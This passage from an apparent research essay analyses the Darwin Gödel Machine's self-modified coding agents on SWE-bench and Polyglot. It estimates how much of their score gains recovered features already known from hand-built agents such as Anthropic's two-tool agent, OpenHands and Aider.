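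With the sixth change, the agent also receives the earlier valid patches, with their scores and test reports, at each new attempt, and is asked to improve on them or take a different approach. Later attempts can then build on earlier ones, but they are no longer independent, so a mistaken idea in the first attempt may carry over to the other two.

### The four changes on Polyglot

The first feature added in the Polyglot lineage was of the same kind as the last one added in the SWE-bench lineage. It makes the agent run the test command for the exercise's programming language. If the tests fail, the agent starts again from the original code with a summary of the results so far. It stops when the tests pass, and after three failures it submits the last attempt. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden, so the command can run only tests in the working copy, such as ones the model wrote. If the model's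 interpretation of an exercise is wrong, its tests may well contain the same error.

The second change extends the editor so that the model can view a range of lines, replace a string, insert text at a given line and undo the last edit. The model can still overwrite whole files. A follow-up change makes the insert command place text after the given line instead of before it. The command still accepts no line number below 1, so it can no longer insert text at the top of a file.

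The last change extracts more information from the test output. Originally the agent counted the letters "ok" anywhere in the output as a pass, so "not ok" counted as both a pass and a failure. The new code reads individual test results for Python, JavaScript and Rust, but still uses the old count for C++, Go and Java. The summary for the next attempt now includes pass rates, error messages and simple advice, such as fixing runtime errors first.

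### Anthropic's two-tool agent

Anthropic wanted to give the model as much control as possible and keep the scaffold small. Its agent has a prompt, a bash tool and an editing tool, and it runs until the model decides it has finished or fills its 200,000-token context. Anthropic built the agent on SWE-agent's code.

The prompt contains brief advice and no fixed workflow. The suggested steps are to explore the repository, write and run a script that reproduces the error, edit the source code, rerun the script and think about edge cases. The prompt also includes a request for minimal changes to non-test files and a note that long, thorough thinking is fine.

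The developers put much of their effort into the tools. They looked for ways the model might misread the tool descriptions, then rewrote the descriptions to prevent those mistakes. For instance, the model sometimes got relative file paths wrong after the agent changed directories, so the developers made the tool require absolute paths.

Anthropic also tried several ways of specifying an edit and found string replacement the most reliable. It gives no figures for the alternatives, so it's unclear how large the advantage was. Its editor has the same uniqueness rule as agent 24's, and it has five commands: `view` (which can show a range of lines), `create`, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`.

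Anthropic does not mention its agent making second attempts, choosing between patches or summarising long histories. Some attempts ended when the model ran out of context. Even so, the agent solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with the model that the Darwin Gödel Machine later used.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent closely resembles Anthropic's. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a blog analysis of two leaderboard entries from December 2024, reprints Anthropic's description of its bash tool. The starting agent's description matches it word for word, including the sed example and a grammatical slip. The two agents' editor descriptions also share most of their sentences.

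The starting agent's editor has a whole-file `edit` command instead of line ranges, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. The task prompt opens with almost the same sentence as Anthropic's but omits the suggested steps.

Zhang and colleagues most likely took Anthropic's published tools and removed features. If so, the changes to the editor mostly restored what they had removed. The SWE-bench lineage added two of the four missing features, and the Polyglot lineage added all four.

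### Precedents in other agents

Partial viewing and string replacement were standard by the time of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run. SWE-agent showed files in a 100-line window and let the model replace a range of lines. Aider had its models write search-and-replace blocks in 2023. OpenHands entered its CodeAct 2.1 agent on the leaderboard a week after Anthropic entered its own agent, and *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* found that the two agents used the same code for their editing tool and nearly the same prompt.

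Some agents already summarised their history, but others did not. Aider has summarised long chats since 2023, and OpenHands has a component called a condenser that can replace older events with a summary written by a model. SWE-agent used a simpler method, replacing old command output with a short placeholder. Anthropic's agent had no method for shortening its history.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also added repeated attempts, which earlier systems already used. In its SWE-bench runs of May 2024, Aider attempted each task up to six times, stopping when an attempt produced edits without errors and broke no existing tests. Agentless, a hand-built system from the same year, generates many patches for each issue, filters them with regression tests and tests that reproduce the bug, and picks the most common remaining patch. DEI, also from 2024, uses a language model to score candidate patches from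 several agents.

Learning from earlier attempts goes back at least to Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model comments on its own failure and reads the comment before trying again. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of self-reflection among the building blocks of handcrafted agents.

None of these earlier agents had the path-based check for test-only patches or the Polyglot agent's test summaries with advice for the next attempt. Both are routine programming, and Anthropic's prompt already served the purpose of the path-based check by asking for changes to files other than tests. The lack of a known precedent is also weak evidence that these features were new, because many agents had unpublished designs. In December 2024, neither of the top two agents on the leaderboard, Amazon Q Developer Agent and devlo, had a published design.

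| Feature | Lineage | Earlier hand-built example | Status before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing part of a file | Both | SWE-agent, 2024 | Standard |
| String replacement | Both | Aider, 2023 | Standard |
| Inserting text and undoing an edit | Polyglot | Anthropic, 2024 | Known, not universal |
| Retrying after an unusable patch | SWE-bench | Aider's SWE-bench runs, 2024 | Known, not universal |
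| Summarising a long history | SWE-bench | Aider, 2023 | Known, not universal |
| Several candidates scored with regression tests | SWE-bench | Agentless, 2024 | Known, not universal |
| A model choosing between patches | SWE-bench | DEI, 2024 | Known, not universal |
| Showing earlier results to later attempts | Both | Reflexion, 2023 | Known, not universal |
| Detecting test-only patches by file path | SWE-bench | None found | Unclear |
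| Language-specific test summaries with advice | Polyglot | None found | Unclear |

### Invented or recalled?

A system can produce a known feature by working it out from a failure or by recalling it from training data. The names of the new editor commands suggest recall. Replacing one passage with another is an obvious idea, but the command and its parameters could have had many different names. Like Anthropic's tool, the SWE-bench lineage has `str_replace`, `old_str` and `new_str`, as well as a `view_range` in which −1 means the end of the file. The Polyglot lineage also has `insert`, `insert_line` and `undo_edit`, and it reuses `new_str` for the text to insert, as Anthropic's tool does.

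The names used for string replacement on SWE-bench came from o1, the model that diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues print o1's suggestions for agents 6 and 24, apparently swapped, since each fits the other agent's code. The suggestion that fits agent 24 specifies the command, both parameters and the rule that the passage must be unique, so the agent implemented a detailed design it had been given. Some of o1's phrases also closely follow Anthropic's description of its own tool.

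It's less clear where o1 got the design. OpenAI gives October 2023 as o1's knowledge cutoff, a year before Anthropic's agent appeared, though later training may have included the tool's description. o1 may also have found the design in the log of the failed task, which it reads before making a suggestion. If Claude had tried to call `str_replace` on an editor that lacked it, the log would contain the failed call and its parameter names.

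Claude would be especially likely to make such a call if Anthropic had trained it with the tool, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. The run's logs are public, so researchers could search them for failed calls by the starting agent. A failed call would explain the names, but probably not the similar wording.

The designers gave hints in both the starting editor's description and the Polyglot instructions for o1. Those instructions include a warning about a formatting mistake in tool definitions, with a parameter called `edit_line_ranges` as the example. The Polyglot run is therefore not a fully independent rediscovery of precise editing.

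Still, the system had to choose useful changes without a list of the missing features, and write code for them that did well in testing. Agent 6 had the same aim as agent 24 but ended up with a clumsy editor. Later agents in the lineage also corrected some earlier mistakes, such as ignoring test scores when choosing a patch.

Programmers also reuse known techniques. One who wanted to add string replacement to this agent would probably copy it from another agent, and it would be just as useful as if they had invented it. The difference between recall and invention matters more for predicting what a longer run would achieve. A system that mostly reproduces known techniques may slow down once it has added the ones that help, while one that can invent new techniques might continue to improve.

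Some experiments could help tell the two apart. Researchers could show o1 the starting agent's code without any failed task and ask for improvements. If it still proposed `str_replace` with the same parameters, the failure did not lead it to the design. They could also repeat the run with models trained before any of these tools existed, although such models might be too weak to modify the agent.

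A stronger test would use a problem that no published agent has solved. For example, researchers could invent a binary file format in which replacing text corrupts the file, and give the agent tasks that require editing such files. If the agent then built a reliable editor for the format, it could not simply have copied the design from an existing agent.

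## How much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench gain was recovery?

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and its evolved agent scored 50.0%. Anthropic's two-tool agent had already scored 49% with the same model. Judged by score alone, 29 of the 30 points gained only brought the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent level with one that people had built by hand.

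The recovered share puts this as a fraction of the gain:

recovered share = (reference score − starting score) / (evolved score − starting score)

All three scores must come from the same model, or the recovered share would mix the effect of a better scaffold with that of a better model. For Anthropic's hand-built agent, the share is (49 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 29/30, or about 97%. Zhang and colleagues compare their evolved agent with another hand-built agent, OpenHands, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. Its recovered share is 31/30, or about 103%.

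### What the share measures

The same formula can be written as 1 − (evolved score − reference score)/(evolved score − starting score). The result depends mostly on the gap between the evolved agent and the hand-built one, which is 1 point out of a total gain of 30 when Anthropic's agent is the reference. The share would still be 93% if the starting score had been 35%, and it would be 97.5% if the starting score had been 10%. So it makes little difference here whether the starting agent's 20.0% came from 60 tasks or 200.

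Flawed tasks have little effect either. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors, but the errors affect all three scores alike, so they mostly cancel out.

A share near 100% means a hand-built agent scored about as high as the evolved agent with the same model. In that case, the final score is not evidence that the run went beyond known practice.

But Anthropic's agent had a prompt with suggested steps and made only one attempt, while the evolved agent had no suggested steps and made three attempts. Some of the points the evolved agent gained from extra attempts may have made up for points a better prompt would have given it.

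The agents needn't solve the same tasks either. OpenHands and Anthropic's agent are closely related, but their results differed on a fifth of the 500 tasks. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both solved 205 tasks, OpenHands alone solved another 60, and Anthropic's agent alone solved another 40.

A share above 100% means only that the hand-built agent scored higher than the evolved one. At 103%, the hand-built agent solved 102 tasks and the evolved one solved 100.

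The recovered share depends much more on the choice of reference agent than on the starting score. Princeton's HAL team, which keeps a leaderboard of AI agents, reproduced a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) scored only 38.0%. With that run as the reference, the recovered share would be 60%. However, the whole run cost $67, or about 13 cents a task, while Zhang and colleagues' estimate for their own agents works out at $5.83 a task. A low score from such a cheap run is a poor guide to the score people already knew how to get from this model.

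Using the highest score on a leaderboard would create the opposite problem, because the best of many scores is probably inflated by luck. Anthropic's agent is a good reference because the starting agent looks like a cut-down copy of it, which is a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on its score.

### Different tasks, prompts and time limits

Anthropic's 49% covers all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the evolved agent's 50.0% covers only 200 of them, from Django (153), Sphinx (25) and Astropy (22). OpenHands solved 53.0% of the full benchmark and 51.0% of the 200 tasks, so it solved about 54% of the other 300. The 200 tasks may be slightly harder than the rest, but a 3-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance.

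If Anthropic's agent also did 2 points worse on the 200 tasks, it would score 47% and the recovered share would fall to 90%. Anthropic's results for individual tasks are public, so anyone could replace this estimate by counting how many of the 200 its agent solved.

Sampling error is a bigger concern. Suppose the evolved agent and OpenHands get different results on a fifth of the 200 tasks, as OpenHands and Anthropic's agent did on the full benchmark. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then √(0.2/200), or about 3.2 points. Dividing by the 30-point gain gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points for the recovered share, so a 95% range around 103% runs from roughly 80% to 125%. The evolved agent could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than OpenHands, but the data are inconsistent with most of its gain lying beyond what OpenHands could do.

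The prompts also differed, and each had an advantage. Zhang and colleagues' prompt lacked Anthropic's suggested steps, but it described how to run the project's tests, which Anthropic's did not. OpenHands copied Anthropic's prompt, but one sentence in its copy named a directory that didn't exist in the OpenHands environment. In several runs the model looked for that directory or tried to create it, so OpenHands might have scored a little higher without this error.

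Accounting for time limits could lower the estimate. Anthropic mentions no limit on its agent except the context length, and some tasks took more than 100 turns. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents under a strict time limit. If that limit lowered the scores of both the starting agent and the evolved agent by 5 points, they would have scored 25% and 55% under Anthropic's conditions, and the recovered share would be (49 − 25)/(55 − 25), or 80%. The 5 points are only an illustration, and the actual effect may have been much smaller.

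### Three attempts against one

The evolved agent can write three patches for a task and submit the best, while Anthropic describes its agent as making a single continuous attempt. Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, don't say how many attempts their agent made, but they describe a single agent and mention no step for choosing between solutions, so it probably made one. A high place on the leaderboard doesn't show how many attempts an agent made, because the SWE-bench team ranks simple agent loops together with systems that generate several solutions and review them.

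A later experiment with OpenHands gives an idea of how much extra attempts raise the score. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports 60.6% with one attempt per task and 66.4% with five. The agent discarded patches that failed tests and submitted the solution that a critic model scored highest. The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, with each doubling adding about 2.5 points. On that curve, three attempts would score about 4 points more than one.

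The gain could be smaller for the evolved agent, which chooses patches more crudely. All Hands AI's filter included tests that reproduce the bug, whereas the evolved agent runs only regression tests, which many wrong patches pass. Perfect choices would make the gain much larger. OpenHands and Anthropic's agent solved 305 tasks between them, so always picking the right patch from the two would have given a score of 61%.

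Adding 4 points to the hand-built agents' scores to adjust for the different number of attempts raises the recovered share from 97% to 110% for Anthropic's agent and from 103% to 117% for OpenHands. Taking 4 points off the evolved agent's score instead gives 112% and 119%. The unadjusted figures therefore probably understate how much of the gain was recovery.

The comparison should match the number of attempts if the question is whether the run found a better scaffold for a single attempt. Matching isn't needed to tell whether the finished agent beat the published scores, because making three attempts is part of the evolved agent's design.

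| Reference agent and assumption | Starting score | Evolved score | Reference score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all 500 tasks | 20% | 50% | 49% | 97% |
| Anthropic, estimated for the 200 tasks | 20% | 50% | 47% | 90% |
| Anthropic, if a time limit cost the other two agents 5 points | 25% | 55% | 49% | 80% |
| Anthropic, with an estimated 4 points for three attempts | 20% | 50% | 53% | 110% |
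| OpenHands, same 200 tasks | 20% | 50% | 51% | 103% |
| OpenHands, with an estimated 4 points for three attempts | 20% | 50% | 55% | 117% |
| The run reproduced by Princeton's HAL team | 20% | 50% | 38% | 60% |

### Swapping the model

Zhang and colleagues also ran the starting agent and the evolved agent on the 200 tasks with two other models, without further self-modification.

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
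|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements aren't tied to one model. The results are also evidence about the starting agent, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer and stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did no better in the starting scaffold but 9.5 points better in the evolved one. The three models scored within 4 points of one another in the starting scaffold and spanned 26.5 points in the evolved one.

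An obvious explanation is that the starting scaffold was a bottleneck. If the model can find a fix but the scaffold makes the fix hard to apply safely, a better model is unlikely to score much higher.

The comparison between the two Claude models is weak evidence for this. In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 scored 1 point lower than Claude 3.5. If the scores are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so 3.7 could be several points better there. The improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 was 10.5 points larger in the evolved scaffold than in the starting one, with a standard error of about 6 points. The true standard errors are probably smaller because the agents ran on the same tasks, but calculating them would require the results for each task.

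o3-mini provides better evidence. Suppose the starting scaffold simply wasted a fixed proportion of every model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0% in the starting scaffold and 50.0% in the evolved one, so it kept two-fifths of its later score. At the same rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have started at about 24% and o3-mini at about 13%. The first figure is within the margin of error of the real 19.0%, but o3-mini actually scored 23.0%, which is too far from 13% to put down to chance easily.

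So the starting scaffold held the Claude models back more than it did o3-mini. One possible reason is that the scaffold limited all three models to tasks that needed only easy edits, most of which each of them could solve. Another is that the evolved scaffold suits Claude in particular. The run tested its agents with Claude, and the new editing commands have the same names as those in Anthropic's own tool. Both could be partly right.

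The two explanations predict different results on individual tasks. If the starting scaffold imposed a cap, the three models should have solved largely the same 40 or so tasks at the start, mostly ones involving short files. If the evolved scaffold suits Claude, the models might well have started out solving different tasks. Zhang and colleagues have released the model output from their experiments, so researchers could check.

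Sheoran's small student project, *Enhancing Claude 3.5 Sonnet Reliability on SWE-bench Verified*, gives some idea of what goes wrong when Claude has no proper editing tool. Given only a shell and a one-sentence prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 10 of 50 tasks (20%). Sheoran then examined 27 failed patches and attributed 12 to errors in using tools or making edits. In five cases, the agent had deleted code the project needed, such as the functions Django uses to check email addresses. All 27 tasks are also among Zhang and colleagues' 200.

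The two 20% scores probably match by coincidence, since a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of nearly 6 points and the shell-only agent had no editor at all. Still, string replacement should make these kinds of mistakes rarer. Sheoran also cites a score of 74.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus, a much later model, from the SWE-bench team's shell-only ranking. A good enough model can therefore work around the lack of an editor.

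The recovered share can also be estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less cleanly. Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports a score of 65.4% for a hand-built agent. Using that score as the reference gives (65.4 − 19.0)/(59.5 − 19.0), or about 115%. This comparison does not hold the model fixed, because Augment's agent relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but used o1 for ensembling, the step that turns several candidate solutions into one answer. The score is also self-reported. Like Augment's agent, however, the evolved agent generates several candidates and can use a model to choose between them.

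Zhang and colleagues don't report a SWE-bench score for a hand-built agent running o3-mini, so we can't tell from the 10-point gain alone how much of it was recovery.

### Which changes brought the points

Zhang and colleagues ran control experiments that change the search procedure, but they don't report an ablation, which would remove the evolved agent's features one at a time and measure the loss. Sakana AI credits the better editing tools and the ranking of several patches, but doesn't say how many points each added.

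The 30-point gain can be roughly split at agent 24, which scored 40.5% and introduced string replacement, the third of the winning lineage's six changes. The first three changes together account for 20.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain. The last three, which include multiple attempts, account for the other 9.5.

Most of the first 20.5 points probably came from string replacement. Zhang and colleagues report that the lineage's score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56. If the agents are numbered by iteration, the drop at iteration 4 came before agent 24, so one of the two earlier changes lowered the score at first. The other could still have helped, and the benefit of either may have appeared only later.

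For the same reason, one of the last three changes seems to have lowered the score. If multiple attempts added about 4 points, as the OpenHands curve suggests, they would explain less than half of the final 9.5 points. Luck may account for some of the rest, because Zhang and colleagues picked the final agent for its high score, and the difference between two agents' scores on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3 points or more.

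A precise editing tool alone doesn't seem to be enough. The agent that evolved on Polyglot had all four features missing from the starting agent's editor, but it scored only 24.5% when Zhang and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench. They compare this with the starting agent's 20.0%, so they presumably used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both.

The Polyglot agent could also still overwrite whole files, and so could agent 6, which scored 23.3%. Agent 24's editor, like Anthropic's, had no command for overwriting an existing file. Perhaps much of the gain came from removing that command, since a model that has it may keep using it even when it also has a safer tool.

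The low scores have other possible explanations. Agent 6 also lacked partial viewing and probably faced fewer tasks. The Polyglot agent's retry loop runs a standard test command for each programming language, which may not work in a project like Django that has its own way of running tests. If the command always fails, the agent throws away its first two attempts, even good ones, and submits the third. A direct test would be to put the overwriting command back into agent 24 and change nothing else.

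The scores along the lineage also can't show what each feature is worth by itself, because a feature's value depends on what the agent already has. For example, three attempts help little if the editor damages the file every time, and help more once some attempts succeed. The feature added second then gets credit for the combination. To separate the effect of the editor from that of repeated attempts, researchers would need to test four agents, pairing the old and new editors each with one attempt and with three. Testing one agent on 200 tasks costs about $1,170 at Zhang and colleagues' average price, though agents that make three attempts would cost more.

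The released logs could at least provide the missing scores between the starting agent and the evolved one, which would show when the score rose. But most agents ran on only 60 tasks, too few to detect an increase of 3 or 4 points.

### Parity with open agents

Although the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by 30 points, Zhang and colleagues claim only that it can reach "performance on par with openly available solutions", and they say it still falls short of the best closed-source agents. By "openly available" they mean OpenHands, which on 16 April 2025 was the highest-scoring open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

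The recovered share agrees with this claim, since an evolved agent that matches a hand-built one has a share of about 100% by definition. Matching a hand-built agent is an impressive result for automation, because the program wrote and tested the changes without a person editing the code. It is much weaker support for Sakana AI's suggestion that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed ones, because catching up with published designs doesn't show that a run can surpass them.

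Closed agents are harder to include in the calculation because their developers may use unpublished techniques and often don't say which model they use. If a closed agent with a higher score runs on a better model, its lead isn't evidence of a better scaffold. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would overtake these agents in a longer run.

They also argue that $22,000 for a run may compare well with the salaries of the engineers who build leading agents. The comparison is reasonable for features that somebody would otherwise have to invent. But Anthropic had already published a working design for string replacement and the other editing commands, and a programmer could have copied it into the starting agent in an afternoon.

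## How much of the Polyglot gain was recovery?

On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Aider, the hand-built agent that Zhang and colleagues chose for comparison, solves about 19% of the exercises at its first attempt with the same model. At face value, the recovered share (the part of the gain that a hand-built agent already had) is about 30%, compared with about 97% on SWE-bench. But Aider's first attempt is a weak reference, and the gain almost disappears when the agents use Claude instead of o3-mini. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems mostly to have fixed a problem that o3-mini had with the starting scaffold on these exercises.

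### Two models and two sets of scores

Zhang and colleagues chose o3-mini to solve the exercises because it sped up testing and avoided Claude's rate limits. As a result, an agent is more likely to become a parent if its scaffold works well for o3-mini, even though Claude then edits the code.

On the 50 exercises used to compare agents during the run, the starting agent solved 7 (14.0%) and the best evolved agent solved 19 (38.0%). On all 225 exercises, they solved 32 and 69. If those totals include the earlier results on the 50, the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 and the evolved agent solved 50. The evolved agent would then have scored 38% on the exercises used in the run and 28.6% on the rest, while the starting agent would have scored about 14% on both.

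Selection bias could explain the gap. The agents may also have adapted to the 50 exercises, since o1 based its suggestions on failures on those exercises. But the 9-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could also be due to chance.

The three repeated runs had a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 50 exercises, only scores of 38%, 42% and 42% fit both figures. If the main run was one of the three, it had the lowest score.

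### Does the evolved agent far surpass Aider?

Zhang et al. and Sakana AI both write that the evolved agent "far surpasses" Aider. The paper plots Aider's score as a dotted line. Aider's leaderboard lists results from Aider's own runs with o3-mini.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | First attempt (pass@1) | After second attempt (pass@2) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 19.1% | 53.8% |
| High | 21.0% | 60.4% |

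Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Aider's command for the medium-effort row doesn't set a level, so medium is apparently the default and the more likely match for the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs. The medium-effort score gives a recovered share of (19.1 − 14.2)/(30.7 − 14.2), or about 30%, and the high-effort score gives 41%. The 30% estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 70%.

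These numbers are hard to interpret because Aider works differently. It is a terminal tool for pair programming. A person asks for a change, the model replies with edits, Aider applies them, and the person tries the result and reports any problems.

On the leaderboard, the model writes its first solution without running it. A script, rather than a person, then sends the model the test errors before the second attempt. Epoch AI reprints part of this message, which includes a statement that the tests are correct and an instruction to fix the code.

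The evolved agent can run commands and start over twice, but it doesn't see the official test results. Its score is 11.6 points above Aider's first attempt, a difference of about three standard errors, so it beats Aider under pass@1. It is 23 points below Aider's second attempt, which uses official feedback. Neither comparison shows which scaffold is better, because the two agents get different information and different chances to correct their work.

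Aider's first-attempt score is a weak reference, as the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. With this model, Aider solves 24.4% of the exercises at the first attempt, or 29.3% with extended thinking. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, which has two tools, solves 35.6%. Before any self-modification, it therefore leads Aider without extended thinking by 11 points, about the same as the evolved agent's lead with o3-mini. Giving the model a shell to try out its code may be enough to explain a lead of this size.

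Zhang and colleagues write that they chose Aider partly because its developers had tested it against Polyglot for over a year. But Aider published the benchmark on 21 December 2024, less than four months before the paper's stated time of writing, 16 April 2025. The benchmark is also meant mainly to compare language models, so Aider's developers had little reason to tune the scaffold for a high first-attempt score.

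The argument that pass@1 is more realistic makes sense for an agent that works alone. But realistic use of Aider includes a person who reports what went wrong, and pass@1 counts only the first attempt, before any such feedback.

A better comparison would be a hand-built agent with a shell, such as OpenHands, running o3-mini under the same rules. At Zhang and colleagues' price of $5 for 60 exercises, testing an agent on the full benchmark would cost about $19, or somewhat more if it made several attempts. Without such a score, we don't know how much of the Polyglot gain was recovery. The 30% figure is probably too low, because most of the features the run added were already known from other agents.

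### Which tests could the evolved agent run?

After each attempt, the evolved agent runs a test command in the exercise's folder. Exercism normally supplies tests with each exercise. If the official test files had still been in that folder, the agent would have received the official test results after its first and second attempts, and its score would not be a pass@1 score.

Zhang and colleagues state that the agent never sees the official results, and the scores support this claim. With Aider, o3-mini's score rose from 19.1% to 53.8% after it saw the official results once. An agent that could see them twice should also have scored well above 30.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine repository contains the code that prepares the exercises, so anyone can check whether it removes the test files.

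Without the official tests, the usefulness of the test command depends on the language and on whether the model has written its own tests. The evolved agent's code is written to read Python results in the format of pytest, a common testing program. Pytest returns an error code when it finds no tests, so the agent would count even a correct solution as a failure and start again. Rust's testing program reports success when there are no tests, but it compiles the code first, so it can still catch a program that doesn't compile.

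### Almost no gain with Claude

Zhang and colleagues also ran both agents on the full benchmark with two Claude models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the starting agent scored 32.0% and the evolved agent 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Each gain is about three of the 225 exercises.

If the starting and evolved agents get different results on a fifth of the exercises, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3 points. The true change for either Claude model could then be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7, so the results are consistent with a small improvement or none.

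Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that these results suggest improvements that "generalize across FMs" (foundation models, the large general-purpose models that run the agents). Sakana AI likewise describes the changes as general improvements "rather than just model-specific tricks". The SWE-bench results support this view, since both of the other models gained at least 10 points there, but the Polyglot results don't. On Polyglot, the Claude models kept less than a tenth of o3-mini's 16.5-point gain, and the difference between o3-mini's gain and their average gain is about three standard errors.

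The Claude models' scores of 33–37% in the evolved scaffold left room for improvement. Exercise instructions can leave out details that the tests require, which would limit any agent's first attempt. But GPT-5 at high effort solves 52.0% of the exercises at its first attempt in Aider, so that limit is well above the Claude models' scores.

The small gain also matters for the claim of self-improvement. Claude does the modifying in the Polyglot run, and the evolved scaffold barely improved Claude's coding. If coding skill carries over to self-modification, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the agent should have become only slightly better at modifying itself.

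When the starting agent made every modification, the best score on the 50 exercises was 28.0%, compared with 38.0% in the main run. This 10-point difference amounts to only five exercises and has a standard error of about 9 points, so the control doesn't settle whether letting modified agents make later modifications raised the score. Another control, which always modified the highest-scoring agent, reached 30.0%. A third kept only the latest working agent and ended at 14.0%, where it had started.

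### Why did o3-mini gain so much?

A mismatch between o3-mini and the starting scaffold would explain why only o3-mini gained much. Aider's scores provide an independent comparison of the models at the first attempt.

| Model | Aider, first attempt | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 19.1% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.4% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Claude and o3-mini are 5 points apart in Aider and 21 points apart in the starting scaffold, where Claude scores 11 points higher than in Aider and o3-mini scores 5 points lower. The 16-point change in the gap is about three standard errors. In the evolved scaffold, the gap shrinks to 6 points. On SWE-bench, the models are instead close together in the starting scaffold and far apart in the evolved one.

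With nearly the same starting agent as on Polyglot, o3-mini scored slightly higher on SWE-bench than either Claude model. This suggests it could use the agent's tools well, even though they closely resemble Anthropic's, so whatever went wrong on Polyglot must be more specific to that benchmark.

Perhaps o3-mini often submitted code it had never run, while Claude tested its work through the shell without being told to. The evolved agent runs a test command after every attempt, so it would add a step that o3-mini had been skipping. Since Claude would already have tested its code, its first attempt would usually pass and the agent would stop, which would explain why Claude gained so little from the extra attempts.

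Another possibility is that o3-mini sometimes described a solution and stopped without editing any files. Most exercises require new code, so if the model had written tests, the test command would usually fail on an unchanged file. The evolved agent would then start again and give o3-mini another chance to make the edit.

Researchers could test both explanations using the starting agent's logs, which the repository includes for Polyglot. They could count the attempts in which the agent made no edits and those in which it ran no code. Comparing o3-mini with Claude would also require logs from the Claude runs. If o3-mini failed in one of these ways much more often than Claude, adding one sentence to the starting prompt might produce much of the gain.

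A less specific explanation is that the run selected agents for their scores with o3-mini, so it would tend to keep changes that suit o3-mini, even if the starting scaffold had no particular fault. If so, a run that used Claude to solve the exercises should find changes that help Claude. Such a run would gain little if Claude was already doing what the new features add.

### Transfer between the two benchmarks

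Zhang and colleagues tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a gain of 14.7 points, or 89% of the Polyglot run's gain. The two agents' Polyglot scores differ by less than half a standard error. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. Its gain of 4.5 points was 15% of the SWE-bench run's gain and could be due to chance.

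The Polyglot agent has the more complete editor, so better editing doesn't explain this asymmetry well, even though it is an obvious candidate for a skill that transfers.

Precise editing should also matter less on Polyglot. Most solutions are new code in a single short file, so the model has to write most of the file anyway. At 10 tokens a line, rewriting a 100-line solution takes 1,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for a 1,000-line file in Django. The SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot more likely came from its other features, such as rejecting empty patches and making several attempts.

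On that account, SWE-bench requires a safe editor and useful retries, while Polyglot mostly requires retries. The SWE-bench agent had both, but the Polyglot agent may have lacked both on SWE-bench because it used an overwriting command and standard test commands.

The asymmetry could also come from the models. If Zhang and colleagues used the usual model for each benchmark, they tested the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with o3-mini and the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with Claude. The table lists the gains over the starting agent by model.

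| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini (presumably) | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2 |
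| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (presumably) | 4.5 |

The Polyglot agent did little to raise Claude's scores on either benchmark, while o3-mini gained at least 10 points in every test. The agent may therefore have done badly on SWE-bench because its features help o3-mini but not Claude, rather than because they suit short exercises but not large projects.

A further experiment shows that the features transfer between programming languages. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot run with Python exercises only and tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did somewhat worse than the agent that evolved on all six languages, but much better than the starting agent and Aider. The improvements are therefore not limited to Python, though they may still work only with o3-mini.

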